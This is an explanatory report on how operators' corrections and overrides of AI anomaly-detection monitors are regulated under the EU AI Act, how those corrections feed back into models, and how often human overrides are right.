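The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets oversight and logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules and narrowed their scope. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, these amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

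The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". They must also be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. The power to override clearly covers correcting a single event. The article does not mention silencing future alarms or changing the model, so an employer can restrict both without taking away that power. It requires confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Under Article 14, a single operator may therefore reject a pump alarm.

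The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its sale and during use. The article specifies which fields to log, including the people who verified a result, only for biometric identification. For other systems, it does not explicitly require a record of the operator's verdict or reason.

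*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that providers need to record more than inputs, outputs and model versions, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from the way people exercised oversight. In the pipeline spill, for example, a log of alarms and restarts would show that the staff restarted the line, but not that an analyst had dismissed the alarm because he distrusted the software. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treats a named reviewer with defined authority and a record of interventions as proof of oversight, but not an organisation chart.

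Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists competent human oversight and monitoring among their duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* states that deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for training labels, because if an operator wrongly rejects an early warning in January and the bearing fails in September, the plant will need January's entry to find out what went wrong. A sensible minimum is to keep each entry for as long as any model version trained on its label is in use.

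Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* is the provision closest to the subject of feedback loops. It requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This clearly covers a pump monitor that updates itself after every rejection. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed in use while engineers retrain it every few months on operators' verdicts. The risk is much the same, since the model's flags still determine which windows operators see and label.

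### Which monitoring systems count as high-risk

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a legal commentary, explains that an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may belong to a product already covered by safety law, such as a medical device, or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 gives the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

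Much depends on the term "safety component", whose new definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to a recital in the Omnibus, systems intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience do not have a safety function. EDF's check on production forecasts would probably fall outside the definition for this reason, even though EDF supplies electricity.

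Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates and notes that the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. For products in that section, the articles on logging, oversight and feedback loops do not apply directly. The likely results for several kinds of monitor are:

| Monitoring system | Likely status | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a water utility of dangerous pressure | High-risk, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
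| Watches patients as part of a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk, through product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Acts as a safety component of a factory machine | Mainly under machinery law | Depends on the machinery rules |
| Schedules pump maintenance to save money, with no danger if it fails | Not high-risk | Not applicable |

The same software could therefore be high-risk in a waterworks but unregulated in a bottling plant. Systems on the market before the December 2027 date are exempt from the Annex III requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later, though Orrick notes that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

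Retraining could count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider who describes regular retraining in that assessment has some protection. The definition is harder to apply to an older system that was never assessed.

### Guidance for plants, medicines and medical devices

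Outside the AI Act, the most relevant advice for industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with Australia's signals intelligence agency and partners from several other countries.

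The guidance recommends keeping a human involved in important decisions and handling a model's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. Its example audit trail, for a predictive maintenance system, contains all operating data, including time stamps, inputs and outputs. The example does not specifically mention operators' corrections, so a plant that copied it could still lose the reason for a rejection. The guidance does call for logs to identify AI separately from users and ordinary machines. For example, if a software agent closes an alarm, the log should not attribute this to an operator.

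CISA and its partners encourage operators to update models with new plant data to reduce false alarms and missed anomalies. They also warn of "inadvertent data poisoning" and advise testing models in simulated environments before deployment. This advice supports a separate approval step for training labels, because a careless rejection can harm the next model only after someone adds it to the training set.

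Medicine manufacturers may face a stricter rule. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, manufacturers should already document the reason for changing or deleting relevant data. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft of Annex 22, on AI, added that manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models in critical applications. Under such a rule, a factory could still use operators' corrections to build a new fixed version of a model and test it before release, but the model could not learn from corrections during production.

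The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since begun to reconsider the exclusion, which was still a proposal. After supporters of generative AI responded to the consultation, the agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather advice on possible safeguards.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Such a plan could cover retraining a patient monitor on clinicians' corrections, with fixed tests that each new version must pass. The plans apply only to medical devices, but a factory could likewise agree on its retraining tests before anyone has seen the new model's results.

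### Does approval slow the response?

Operators may object that they do not have time for all this approval. During a major upset, a control room can receive several alarms a minute, too many to get a second signature for each. Even on a quiet day, a five-minute check of all 19 flags from the pump monitor would take a second person more than an hour and a half.

The plant can avoid most of the delay by setting separate permissions for each action. The operator can reject a flag immediately, and a reviewer can check it the next day, before the label enters the training data. Stopping a pump should never need approval. Waiting for a second person is worthwhile mainly when the operator wants to dismiss a critical alarm and keep equipment running or restart it. The Norwegian guideline suggests that only about 5% of alarms should have high priority, which would be about one flag a day for the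 pump monitor.

In the pipeline spill, the control room consulted a second analyst, who shared the first one's belief about vapour in the line. A second signature helps only if the second person has other evidence, such as a reading from a different instrument or a report from someone at the site. CISA's guidance similarly advises training staff to check a model's output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

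An operator in a hurry may pick whichever reason code is at the top of the list, and a false reason is worse than none because it looks like evidence. The plant can let operators fill in the reason later in the shift. If a correction still has no reason by the end of the shift, it can stay in the event record while the engineers leave it out of the model's training data.

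## How does a correction change the model?

An accepted correction can affect later detections in five ways. Engineers can move the threshold, change the weights of multiple detectors, retrain the model, edit its stored examples of normal data, or add the correction to a language model's prompt. Each method applies a judgement about one window to others that nobody has reviewed, so even correctly rejecting one alert can cause the system to miss a real fault in another window.

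An invented extension of the pump monitor shows how. Suppose it combines a vibration detector and a temperature detector, which give each window the scores z1 and z2. The overall score is

score = w1·z1 + w2·z2,

where both weights are 0.5, and the monitor flags any window that scores above 0.5. It flags these three:

| Window | Vibration score (z1) | Temperature score (z2) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
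| False alarm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Fault A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Fault B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The operator looks at the first window and correctly rejects it.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold is the simplest response, but here it can't remove the false alarm without also losing fault A, because both have the same score. A threshold of 0.60 would leave all three windows unflagged, and any lower threshold would still flag the false alarm. Changing the threshold changes how far down the ranking the monitor flags windows, but not the order of the ranking.

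Even when the ranking is good, engineers need to know how many faults a new threshold would miss. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) estimates this from experts' labels. Its method looks for inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a brain scan showing a disease absent from that data.

The title is confusing for anyone used to alarms because the researchers call normal inputs "positive". Their false positive rate is therefore the share of anomalies that the system accepts as normal. For the pump monitor, that is 20% (20 missed faults out of 100), not the 5% of normal windows that it flags. The method keeps the share of missed anomalies below a chosen limit, α, which was 5% in the experiments. It puts no limit on false alarms, though it is designed to send experts as few cases as α allows.

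With scores that rise as data look less normal, the procedure is:

1. Flag everything at first, so that an expert labels every case.
2. Once a safe threshold exists, have the expert label every flagged case and a random sample of the unflagged ones (one in five in the experiments).
3. Estimate the share of anomalies that each possible threshold would miss. An anomaly found in the random sample counts five times, to make up for those that nobody checked.
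4. Choose the highest threshold τ for which m(τ) + ψ ≤ α, where m(τ) is the estimated share missed and ψ is a safety margin.

If experts find 390 anomalies among the flags and two in the random sample, those two count as ten. The estimated share missed at the current threshold is then 10 out of 400, or 2.5%.

The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of anomalies found, so halving it takes about four times as many anomalies. Vishwakarma and colleagues derived a margin that holds, with a chosen probability, at all times and for all thresholds at once. An ordinary confidence interval would not be valid, because each threshold affects which cases the experts see next and the software recalculates after every case. When the researchers left the margin out, the system exceeded the 5% limit.

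The estimate uses only cases that experts have labelled as anomalies, so only confirmations and newly found misses allow the threshold to rise. An operator who rejected 500 false alarms and confirmed no anomalies would still have to review everything.

The method also needs many anomalies. In simulations where anomalies made up 20% of the data, experts had to label about 1,770 cases before the system could safely accept any by itself, and at 2.5% they had to label about 14,170. Both totals include roughly 354 anomalies. The pump monitor has 100 faults a month, so someone would have to examine every window for three and a half months, about 36,000 in all, to find that many. After that, checking one in five unflagged windows would add about 63 windows a day to the 19 flagged ones, if the threshold ended up near its present level.

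The benefit was large on image benchmarks. The usual fixed threshold, which accepts 95% of normal images, also accepted between 60% and 96% of anomalous ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues kept that share at or below 5% while the data stayed the same, using the benchmarks' correct labels in place of experts. Their experiments used a smaller margin than the one they proved, because the proven one can be too cautious. At 354 anomalies, the proven margin is more than four times as wide, so a plant that required the full guarantee would have to wait much longer.

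The guarantee also no longer holds if the anomalies change. In that case, the researchers used only the most recent anomalies to estimate the share missed. A shorter history revealed the change sooner, but it also widened the margin and so sent more cases to the experts.

In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) addressed poor ranking by updating the scores as well as the threshold. Their software periodically trains a small neural network on the anomalies that experts have identified so far. In some settings, this raised the share of normal images that the system could accept without review by more than 40%. But when the anomalies changed abruptly, the system at first missed more of them than the version with fixed scores, because it had adapted to the old kind. The labels again came from benchmarks, and the formal guarantee covers a more cautious version of the system than the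 one they tested.

### Reweighting several detectors

Changing the weights can reorder the pump windows. Suppose the rejection shifts them from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), so that vibration counts for less. The false alarm's score drops to 0.48 and the alarm disappears, while fault A's score rises to 0.68. But fault B's score falls to 0.45, so a real fault is no longer flagged even though the operator's rejection was correct.

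No other weights would solve this unless one were negative, because the false alarm scores at least as high as fault B on both detectors. To tell the two apart, the monitor needs either another measurement or the information that explained the false alarm, such as a test schedule.

Reweighting works better when one detector has become irrelevant. Das, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, give the example of a security monitor that treats logins outside office hours as suspicious. Once staff work from home, such logins are weak evidence of an attack, and analysts can reduce that detector's weight by rejecting its alerts, without affecting the other detectors.

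An earlier paper, *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017), applied the idea to a common detector called an isolation forest. Each tree in the forest repeatedly splits the data at random values until each point is alone. Unusual points usually need fewer splits, so a short path through the tree indicates an anomaly. The researchers used 100 trees and gave every node (a branching point or endpoint) its own weight. Each node covers a region of the data, so feedback on one data point mainly changes the scores of points in the same regions.

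Their method, active anomaly discovery, shows the analyst the item with the highest score, records the answer and calculates new weights. Leaving out two minor terms, the new weights w are those that minimise

(C/|A|) Σ max(0, q − w·z) + (1/|N|) Σ max(0, w·z − q) + ‖w − w₀‖².

The score q separates the top 3% of items from the rest. The first sum penalises confirmed anomalies, A, that score below q, and the second penalises rejected items, N, that score above it. The last term discourages large departures from the equal starting weights, w₀. The constant C was 100, so the formula penalised a confirmed anomaly below q far more heavily than a rejected item above it.

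This would help fault B only if someone had confirmed it. With q = 0.5, the shift to (0.3, 0.7) puts fault B 0.05 below q, which adds a penalty of 100 × 0.05 = 5. Leaving the false alarm at 0.60 adds a penalty of only 0.10, so the calculation would keep both on the screen. If nobody has labelled fault B, it does not appear in the formula, and only the last term limits the damage. Confirmations are therefore worth collecting even though they override nothing, because they protect known faults from later rejections.

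Das and colleagues compared the forest with and without feedback on eight public datasets, where 0.9% to 7% of the items were anomalies. After 60 or 100 answers, depending on the dataset, feedback had significantly increased the number of anomalies found in most cases. It sometimes doubled that number and never reduced it. The analyst was simulated and always gave the correct label. The count also measures how quickly someone finds anomalies in a fixed dataset, which is not quite the same as how many faults a live monitor would miss.

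Methods differ in what they do when someone confirms an anomaly. In the version that *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) applies to astronomy, a confirmation leaves the model unchanged and the software presents the next candidate. The confirmed anomaly affects the next update to the weights, because the new weights have to rank it above the rejected items.

### Retraining after a software update

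Retraining can change much more than a threshold or a set of weights. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested it on an automated valet parking system at the University of Stuttgart. Four driverless vehicles rely on seven server programs (services) that handle maps, logins, parking spaces and similar tasks. The monitor reads each service's processor and memory use once a second.

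No single detector suited all seven services, so the researchers trained a neural network to pick one of seven detectors for each. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network makes choices and receives a numerical reward for the results. It gained 40 points for a correct detection and 0.1 for correctly raising no alarm, and lost 15 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed anomaly. On test data with deliberately injected faults, the network reached an F1 score of 0.69, while no single detector used for every service exceeded 0.11.

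Experts' feedback arrives some time after the choice it concerns, and the system handles the delay in several steps:

1. It stores each choice, together with the data behind it, in a buffer of pending cases indexed by time.
2. When an expert validates or corrects a detection, the software finds the matching case, adds the reward and moves it to the main training store.
3. Three statistical tests compare recent data with earlier data. If all three find a change, the dashboard alerts the expert that retraining is probably worthwhile.
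4. The operator decides whether to start retraining.
5. Each training batch takes 60% of its cases from after the change and 40% from before it, so that the network keeps practising on the old conditions.

The researchers then installed a real software update. The processor load of the parking-space service had been steady, but now often dropped to zero or rose close to its maximum. F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.52, and all three tests detected a change after about ten minutes. Retraining raised F1 to 0.65 on the new data, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Most of the improvement came in the first 4,000 to 5,000 of the 10,000 training steps. Retraining also improved results on data from before the update, raising the score from 0.64 to 0.69.

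The "expert" in this test was also simulated. The researchers injected faults into the updated system and passed the correct labels through the feedback interface. The recovery therefore shows what retraining can achieve with perfect corrections, after one update to one system. The researchers chose the 60/40 split by trial but report no results for other mixtures, so it is unclear how much of the stability comes from the split.

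Rewards can also come directly from operators. In *Interactive Learning for Network Anomaly Monitoring and Detection with Human Guidance* (2023), a network administrator's response to each alarm influences the reward. The stated aim includes detecting what "the human operators may feel is wrong". A model trained this way is designed to fit the operators' labels, whether or not they match ground truth.

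### What happens when nobody answers

Operators won't answer every flag, so engineers have to decide how retraining should treat the unanswered ones. Weiß and colleagues treat every flagged anomaly as a false alarm unless an expert validates it. They want to reduce alert fatigue by using only verified anomalies as examples of what should raise an alarm.

For the pump monitor, this default would usually be right. If operators answer a random half of the month's 580 flags, 250 of the 290 unanswered flags are false alarms. The other 40 are real faults, but they enter the training data as false alarms, as if a careless operator had rejected them. Under the rewards used in Stuttgart, the network would lose 15 points for each of these faults when it should have earned 40.

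In practice, the unanswered half of the flags would not be a random sample. An operator dealing with a serious breakdown may never go back and validate the flag that revealed it. Other operators may postpone difficult cases, as the satellite experts did with about a third of their events. Under this default, postponing a decision has the same effect on training as rejecting the flag.

Engineers could instead leave unanswered flags out of training. This would leave them with fewer examples and overrepresent the kinds of alarm that operators find time to answer, but the data would not contain verdicts that nobody gave.

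The Stuttgart system makes the opposite assumption about services that nobody has labelled, treating the original verdicts on them as correct. An expert investigating a problem typically labels one or a few of the seven services, but the network needs a reward for all of them because they share part of its structure. The software therefore gives the unlabelled services pseudo-rewards based on this assumption.

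Suppose the expert labels a fault in the parking-space service while the monitor misses a related fault in the central coordinating service. The pseudo-reward then reinforces the network's failure to report the second fault. Such cases are plausible because problems in one service often spread to others, which is why the researchers designed the network to compare services.

Under the two rules, an ignored flag counts as a false alarm by itself, but apparently as a correct detection if the expert labels a different service at the same moment. Weiß and colleagues did not measure the effect of either rule, and a simulated expert who supplies correct labels reveals little about what happens when real experts stay silent.

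### Editing a memory of normal data

Some detectors store examples of normal data, and people can edit these examples directly. The detector in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* inspects photographs of products. It divides each photograph into 784 patches, describes each patch with 1,536 numbers, and compares the patches with a memory bank built from photographs of normal products. The photograph's score is the average distance between its most unusual patch and the nine nearest entries in the bank.

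When an inspector rejects a detection, the software adds that image's patches to the bank. Similar products then score lower immediately, without retraining. However, many of the new patches duplicate existing ones, and these duplicates can make previously correct verdicts wrong. A filter therefore admits a patch only if it lies further from the bank than the median patch from a normal image.

They tested the method on 15 categories of products and materials, with 20 random splits of the images in each. They measured the results on images that had never been corrected, because an image whose own patches are in the bank will always look normal. They used AUROC, the chance that a random defective item scores higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

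| Category | Before corrections | All patches added | Filtered patches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.972 | 0.927 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Pill | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| Grid | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.835 |

Four categories improved clearly, including the toothbrushes, which needed only about 13 reviews. Another four became significantly worse without the filter, but only the grid category did with it. When the detector started with just ten normal images, as it might on a new production line, corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set.

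The gain from corrections comes entirely from the extra normal examples. For toothbrushes, adding every normal image in the review pool worked just as well, with an AUROC of 0.974, but finding those images would have meant labelling about 29 images. Reviewing only the detector's errors took fewer than half as many labels.

Missed defects were much harder to correct. For each one, the software removed nearby entries from the memory bank so that similar products would look less normal. On the toothbrushes, these removals alone made the detector slightly worse, at 0.814. When the researchers targeted the removals at the patch that had determined the score, AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55 in a smaller test. A missed defect resembles normal products, so deleting the entries around it makes those products look abnormal too. Adding a second memory bank for known defects also lowered AUROC, by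 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws. This route therefore helps with rejections but not with the anomalies that operators add.

The invented pump faults show that even a correct rejection can carry a risk. If a detector of this kind used the two scores as its data, storing the false alarm (0.9, 0.3) as normal would put a normal example only 0.1 away from fault B. Fault A, about 0.71 away, would be much safer. The filter would not help, because it checks whether an entry is new, not whether it is close to a fault.

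The inspector in these experiments was simulated and never made a mistake. A wrong answer could do significant harm on a new line, because one defective product labelled "normal" can add up to 784 patches to a bank that starts with 78. The method also works only for detectors that store examples explicitly, which excludes models such as a network that predicts the next reading.

### Adding past corrections to a prompt

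A language model that explains detections can use corrections without any change to its parameters. *An Agentic AI Pipeline for Appliance-Level Energy Anomaly Detection and LLM-Driven Recommendations* (Falouz, Elmir and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for seven office appliances, including a fridge, a kettle and a printer. Each appliance has its own detector for unusual electricity use. A language model then receives background information about the event and writes a diagnosis with a likely cause, an urgency and a recommended action.

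The facility manager can correct a diagnosis through a form on the dashboard. Each night, the software searches for stored corrections that match a new event by appliance, pattern type and time of day, and adds them to the model's prompt. If the manager has explained that the coffee machine's morning spike is a cleaning cycle, the prompt includes that explanation the next time a similar spike occurs.

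This route can preserve the operator's reason in words, which a threshold or a weight cannot. It is also easy to undo, since deleting the entry removes its influence on future diagnoses. But the correction changes only how the language model interprets a flag, not the detector itself, which will flag the same kind of spike the next time it occurs.

Here, too, a correct explanation can hide a fault. If the coffee machine's heating element fails during the usual cleaning time and produces a pattern similar to cleaning, the prompt will contain a plausible, harmless explanation. Some fixed rules limit this risk. For example, any anomaly in the fridge or water dispenser between 10 pm and 6 am is urgent, regardless of the language model's output.

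Falouz and colleagues did not measure whether the corrections improve anything. They tested five language models on 16 invented scenarios, and the average scores for the diagnoses ranged from 85.4 to 90.4 out of 100. They left the effect of feedback for future work because measuring it would require a sustained supply of expert-checked corrections.

### Corrections from people at work

Simulated feedback lets researchers run the same detector with and without corrections and compare the results, which is harder in a working factory or company.

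In *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) involved real experts in monitoring a Jacquard loom, which weaves patterned fabric. Their system combines four detectors and summarises their combined output as readable rules about the sensor values. Experts can change the detectors' weights, switch detectors off and edit the rules.

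The best of the four detectors had an AUROC of 0.977. The worst had 0.076, which means it nearly always scored normal data higher than anomalies. An automatic combination of all four, after some filtering, reached 0.995.

The experts then removed rules that described known operating conditions. After the first fault, they kept a rule for high current combined with a drop in voltage. The second fault looked different, so they added a rule for high current with a distorted waveform. The third fault needed no new rule. The researchers report that the edits reduced background noise and revealed hidden anomalies. However, the 0.995 score predates the edits, and they give no score for the edited version. With only three anomalous episodes in about 260,000 events, even a perfect score would be weak evidence.

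Walmart has used feedback on a much larger scale. *Anomaly Detection for Incident Response at Scale* (Wang, Tangirala and colleagues, 2024) describes AI Detect and Respond, which monitors the retailer's sales and computer systems. In a trial of about three months, it ran more than 3,000 models for over 25 teams. Alerts arrive as Slack messages with buttons for marking them true or false, and the software stores the answers for retraining.

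At Walmart, a daily job checks for models whose data have changed or whose number of alerts suggests a problem. It sends the responsible team a graph comparing the model before and after retraining. Retraining goes ahead when the team approves it or, if the team doesn't reply, when a time limit expires. In the Stuttgart system, an operator has to start retraining.

In the trial, the system detected 63% of major incidents and shortened the average time to detection by more than seven minutes. In four case studies, it produced 90% to 99% less noise than other alerts. It covered all ten incidents across three specialised teams, but 27 of 48 for the operations team, which handles a much wider range of problems.

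None of these figures isolates the effect of feedback, because the comparison is with Walmart's other alerts and the new system also introduced different detectors, checks for changing data and a rule that holds back alerts for brief spikes. Wang and colleagues do not report how many alerts the teams marked, or how the same models performed without that feedback. With more than 3,000 models, Walmart could measure the effect of feedback by retraining a random half of them without it and comparing the two halves over the following months.

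## How often are operators right when they override?

An operator who reviews a detection can accept or reject it, and either choice may be right or wrong.

| | Operator accepts the flag | Operator rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | Rightly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
| Nothing is wrong | Wrongly accepts | Rightly rejects |

Automation bias leads operators to accept false alarms (a commission error) and to overlook faults that the model did not flag (an omission error). But after many false alarms, alarm fatigue leads them to dismiss alarms by reflex, including real ones.

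Measuring accuracy by the share of overrides that were right can hide alarm fatigue. Suppose two teams in a pump room each review the same 580 flags from one month, of which 80 are real faults and 500 are false alarms.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms rejected | 480 | 490 |
| Real faults rejected | 20 | 40 |
| Overrides that were right | 96% | 92% |
| Flagged faults dismissed | 25% | 50% |

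Team B dismisses twice as many real faults as the other team, but its overrides are right nearly as often because most of the alerts either team rejects are false alarms. Many studies report only the share of overrides that were right.

### Overridden medication warnings

Hospitals have studied overrides closely, because reviewers can compare a warning and the doctor's order with the patient's notes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 warnings about dose, age or kidney function in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The software applied fixed rules and did not require the doctor to respond. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each warning suited the patient and whether the doctor had reacted appropriately.

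| | Doctor followed the warning | Doctor overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning was relevant | 13 | 15 |
| Warning was irrelevant | 14 (8 inappropriately, 6 unclear) | 340 |

The doctors were right in 340 of their 355 overrides (96%), but the other 15 dismissed more than half of the 28 relevant warnings. Counting both overrides and accepted warnings, the reviewers approved of 353 responses. If the doctors had overridden every warning without reading it, they would have been right 354 times but missed all 28 relevant warnings.

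The 96% is probably higher than the figure for all the hospital's warnings, because Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of warning that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also found some cases hard to judge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.47 on whether a warning was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate.

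The software's log was even less reliable. It listed 182 of the 382 warnings as accepted, because the doctor had withdrawn the order, but the patients' records showed that in 155 of these cases the doctor had prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The same error could occur in a monitoring dashboard's log. If an operator confirmed a pump fault to clear the screen and then left the pump running, the detection would be logged as accepted, although the operator had in practice ignored it.

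Results vary widely between hospitals and kinds of warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of warnings.

| Subject of the warning | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
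| Risks for older patients | 14–57% |

Overrides of allergy warnings were usually appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. A pump operator has similar knowledge when a machine has vibrated in the same way for years. The range for drug interactions is so wide that it probably reflects differences between reviewers as well as doctors, since each study set its own criteria.

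The lowest overall approval rate for overrides in the review comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Reviewers approved of 85 of 289 overrides (29%). Most of the approved overrides were for patients whose kidney function had dipped temporarily or was fluctuating. Prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, although the first group may also have treated different patients.

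The share of overrides that are right can be low even when clinicians are careful. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at drug-interaction warnings in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the warnings, far more than the doctors in Seoul did, yet reviewers approved of only 338 of 496 overrides (68%). This is partly because the researchers sampled the clinicians who overrode most often. But better warnings also leave fewer false alarms to reject, so wrong overrides make up a larger share of the total. If engineers cut the pump monitor's false alarms from 500 to 80, and Team A was as careful as before, still rejecting 96% of false alarms and 25% of real faults, only 79% of its overrides would be right.

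Inappropriate overrides appear much riskier than appropriate ones. One intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These counts include potential events, so not all of these patients came to harm.

### Alarms that people stop answering

Bedside monitors are more like pump monitors than prescribing software is, because they check a continuous stream of measurements. *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research at a children's hospital based on 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. The monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, about one every three minutes, and only 50 required action. The nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes.

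In the study, 0.4% of alarms were actionable, so a nurse who ignored every alarm would have been right 99.6% of the time. An alarm can be correct without being actionable, such as when it reports a brief change that needs no treatment, so this figure doesn't show how often the monitor was wrong.

According to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, participants in psychology experiments soon learned to ignore alarms that were often false, or to answer them more slowly. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that intensive-care nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day and sometimes ignore them or turn them off inappropriately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions.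 The pump monitor raises only 19 flags a day, of which two or three are real faults, so it should cause much less fatigue than a hospital ward does.

Response rates to machine-learning alerts can differ widely between systems. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of another sepsis model's alerts in 2023. The developers of TREWS worked with nurses and doctors from the start, which may have helped, but the two systems also differed in their data, targets and institutional support.

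Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, but this figure doesn't show how often they were right to reject the others.

There is much less evidence from security centres and industrial plants. The university security centre had only seven outright conflicts between an analyst and the AI agent, too few to calculate a reliable rate. The Michigan pipeline spill shows how much harm a wrong rejection can do, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often operators make that mistake.

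### Overrides in shops, hiring and child welfare

Three well-known field studies examined people who overrode algorithms at work. None involved anomaly detection, but they help show when human knowledge is useful.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where software recommended which products to stock and merchants could overrule it. Allowing overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall. The merchants' changes improved results for products whose sales were still growing but harmed results for mature and declining ones. Software has little sales history for a growing product, so the merchant's knowledge is more useful. In pump monitoring, the equivalent would be a newly installed pump.

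*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation. Those who did so more often, with similar applicants to choose from, hired people who left sooner. On average, the managers' exceptions made hiring worse, although they may have known things that the test did not measure.

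De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found a more favourable result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the software show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The call itself and other records gave them evidence that did not depend on the score.

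The main condition for a useful override is probably that the operator has information the model lacks, such as the sound of a pump bearing or the reading on a second gauge. An operator who sees only the model's score and an hourly average has little basis for disagreeing.

The three studies also measured success differently, by profit, length of employment and a recalculated score. The recalculated score can show that the software displayed the wrong number, but not whether a child was in danger.

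### When the model changes a correct judgement

To measure automation bias directly, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the model. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate displayed. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

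The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a particular DNA test needs at least 25%. In the 560 assessments made with AI, participants followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times, so by this measure its advice did slightly more harm than good.

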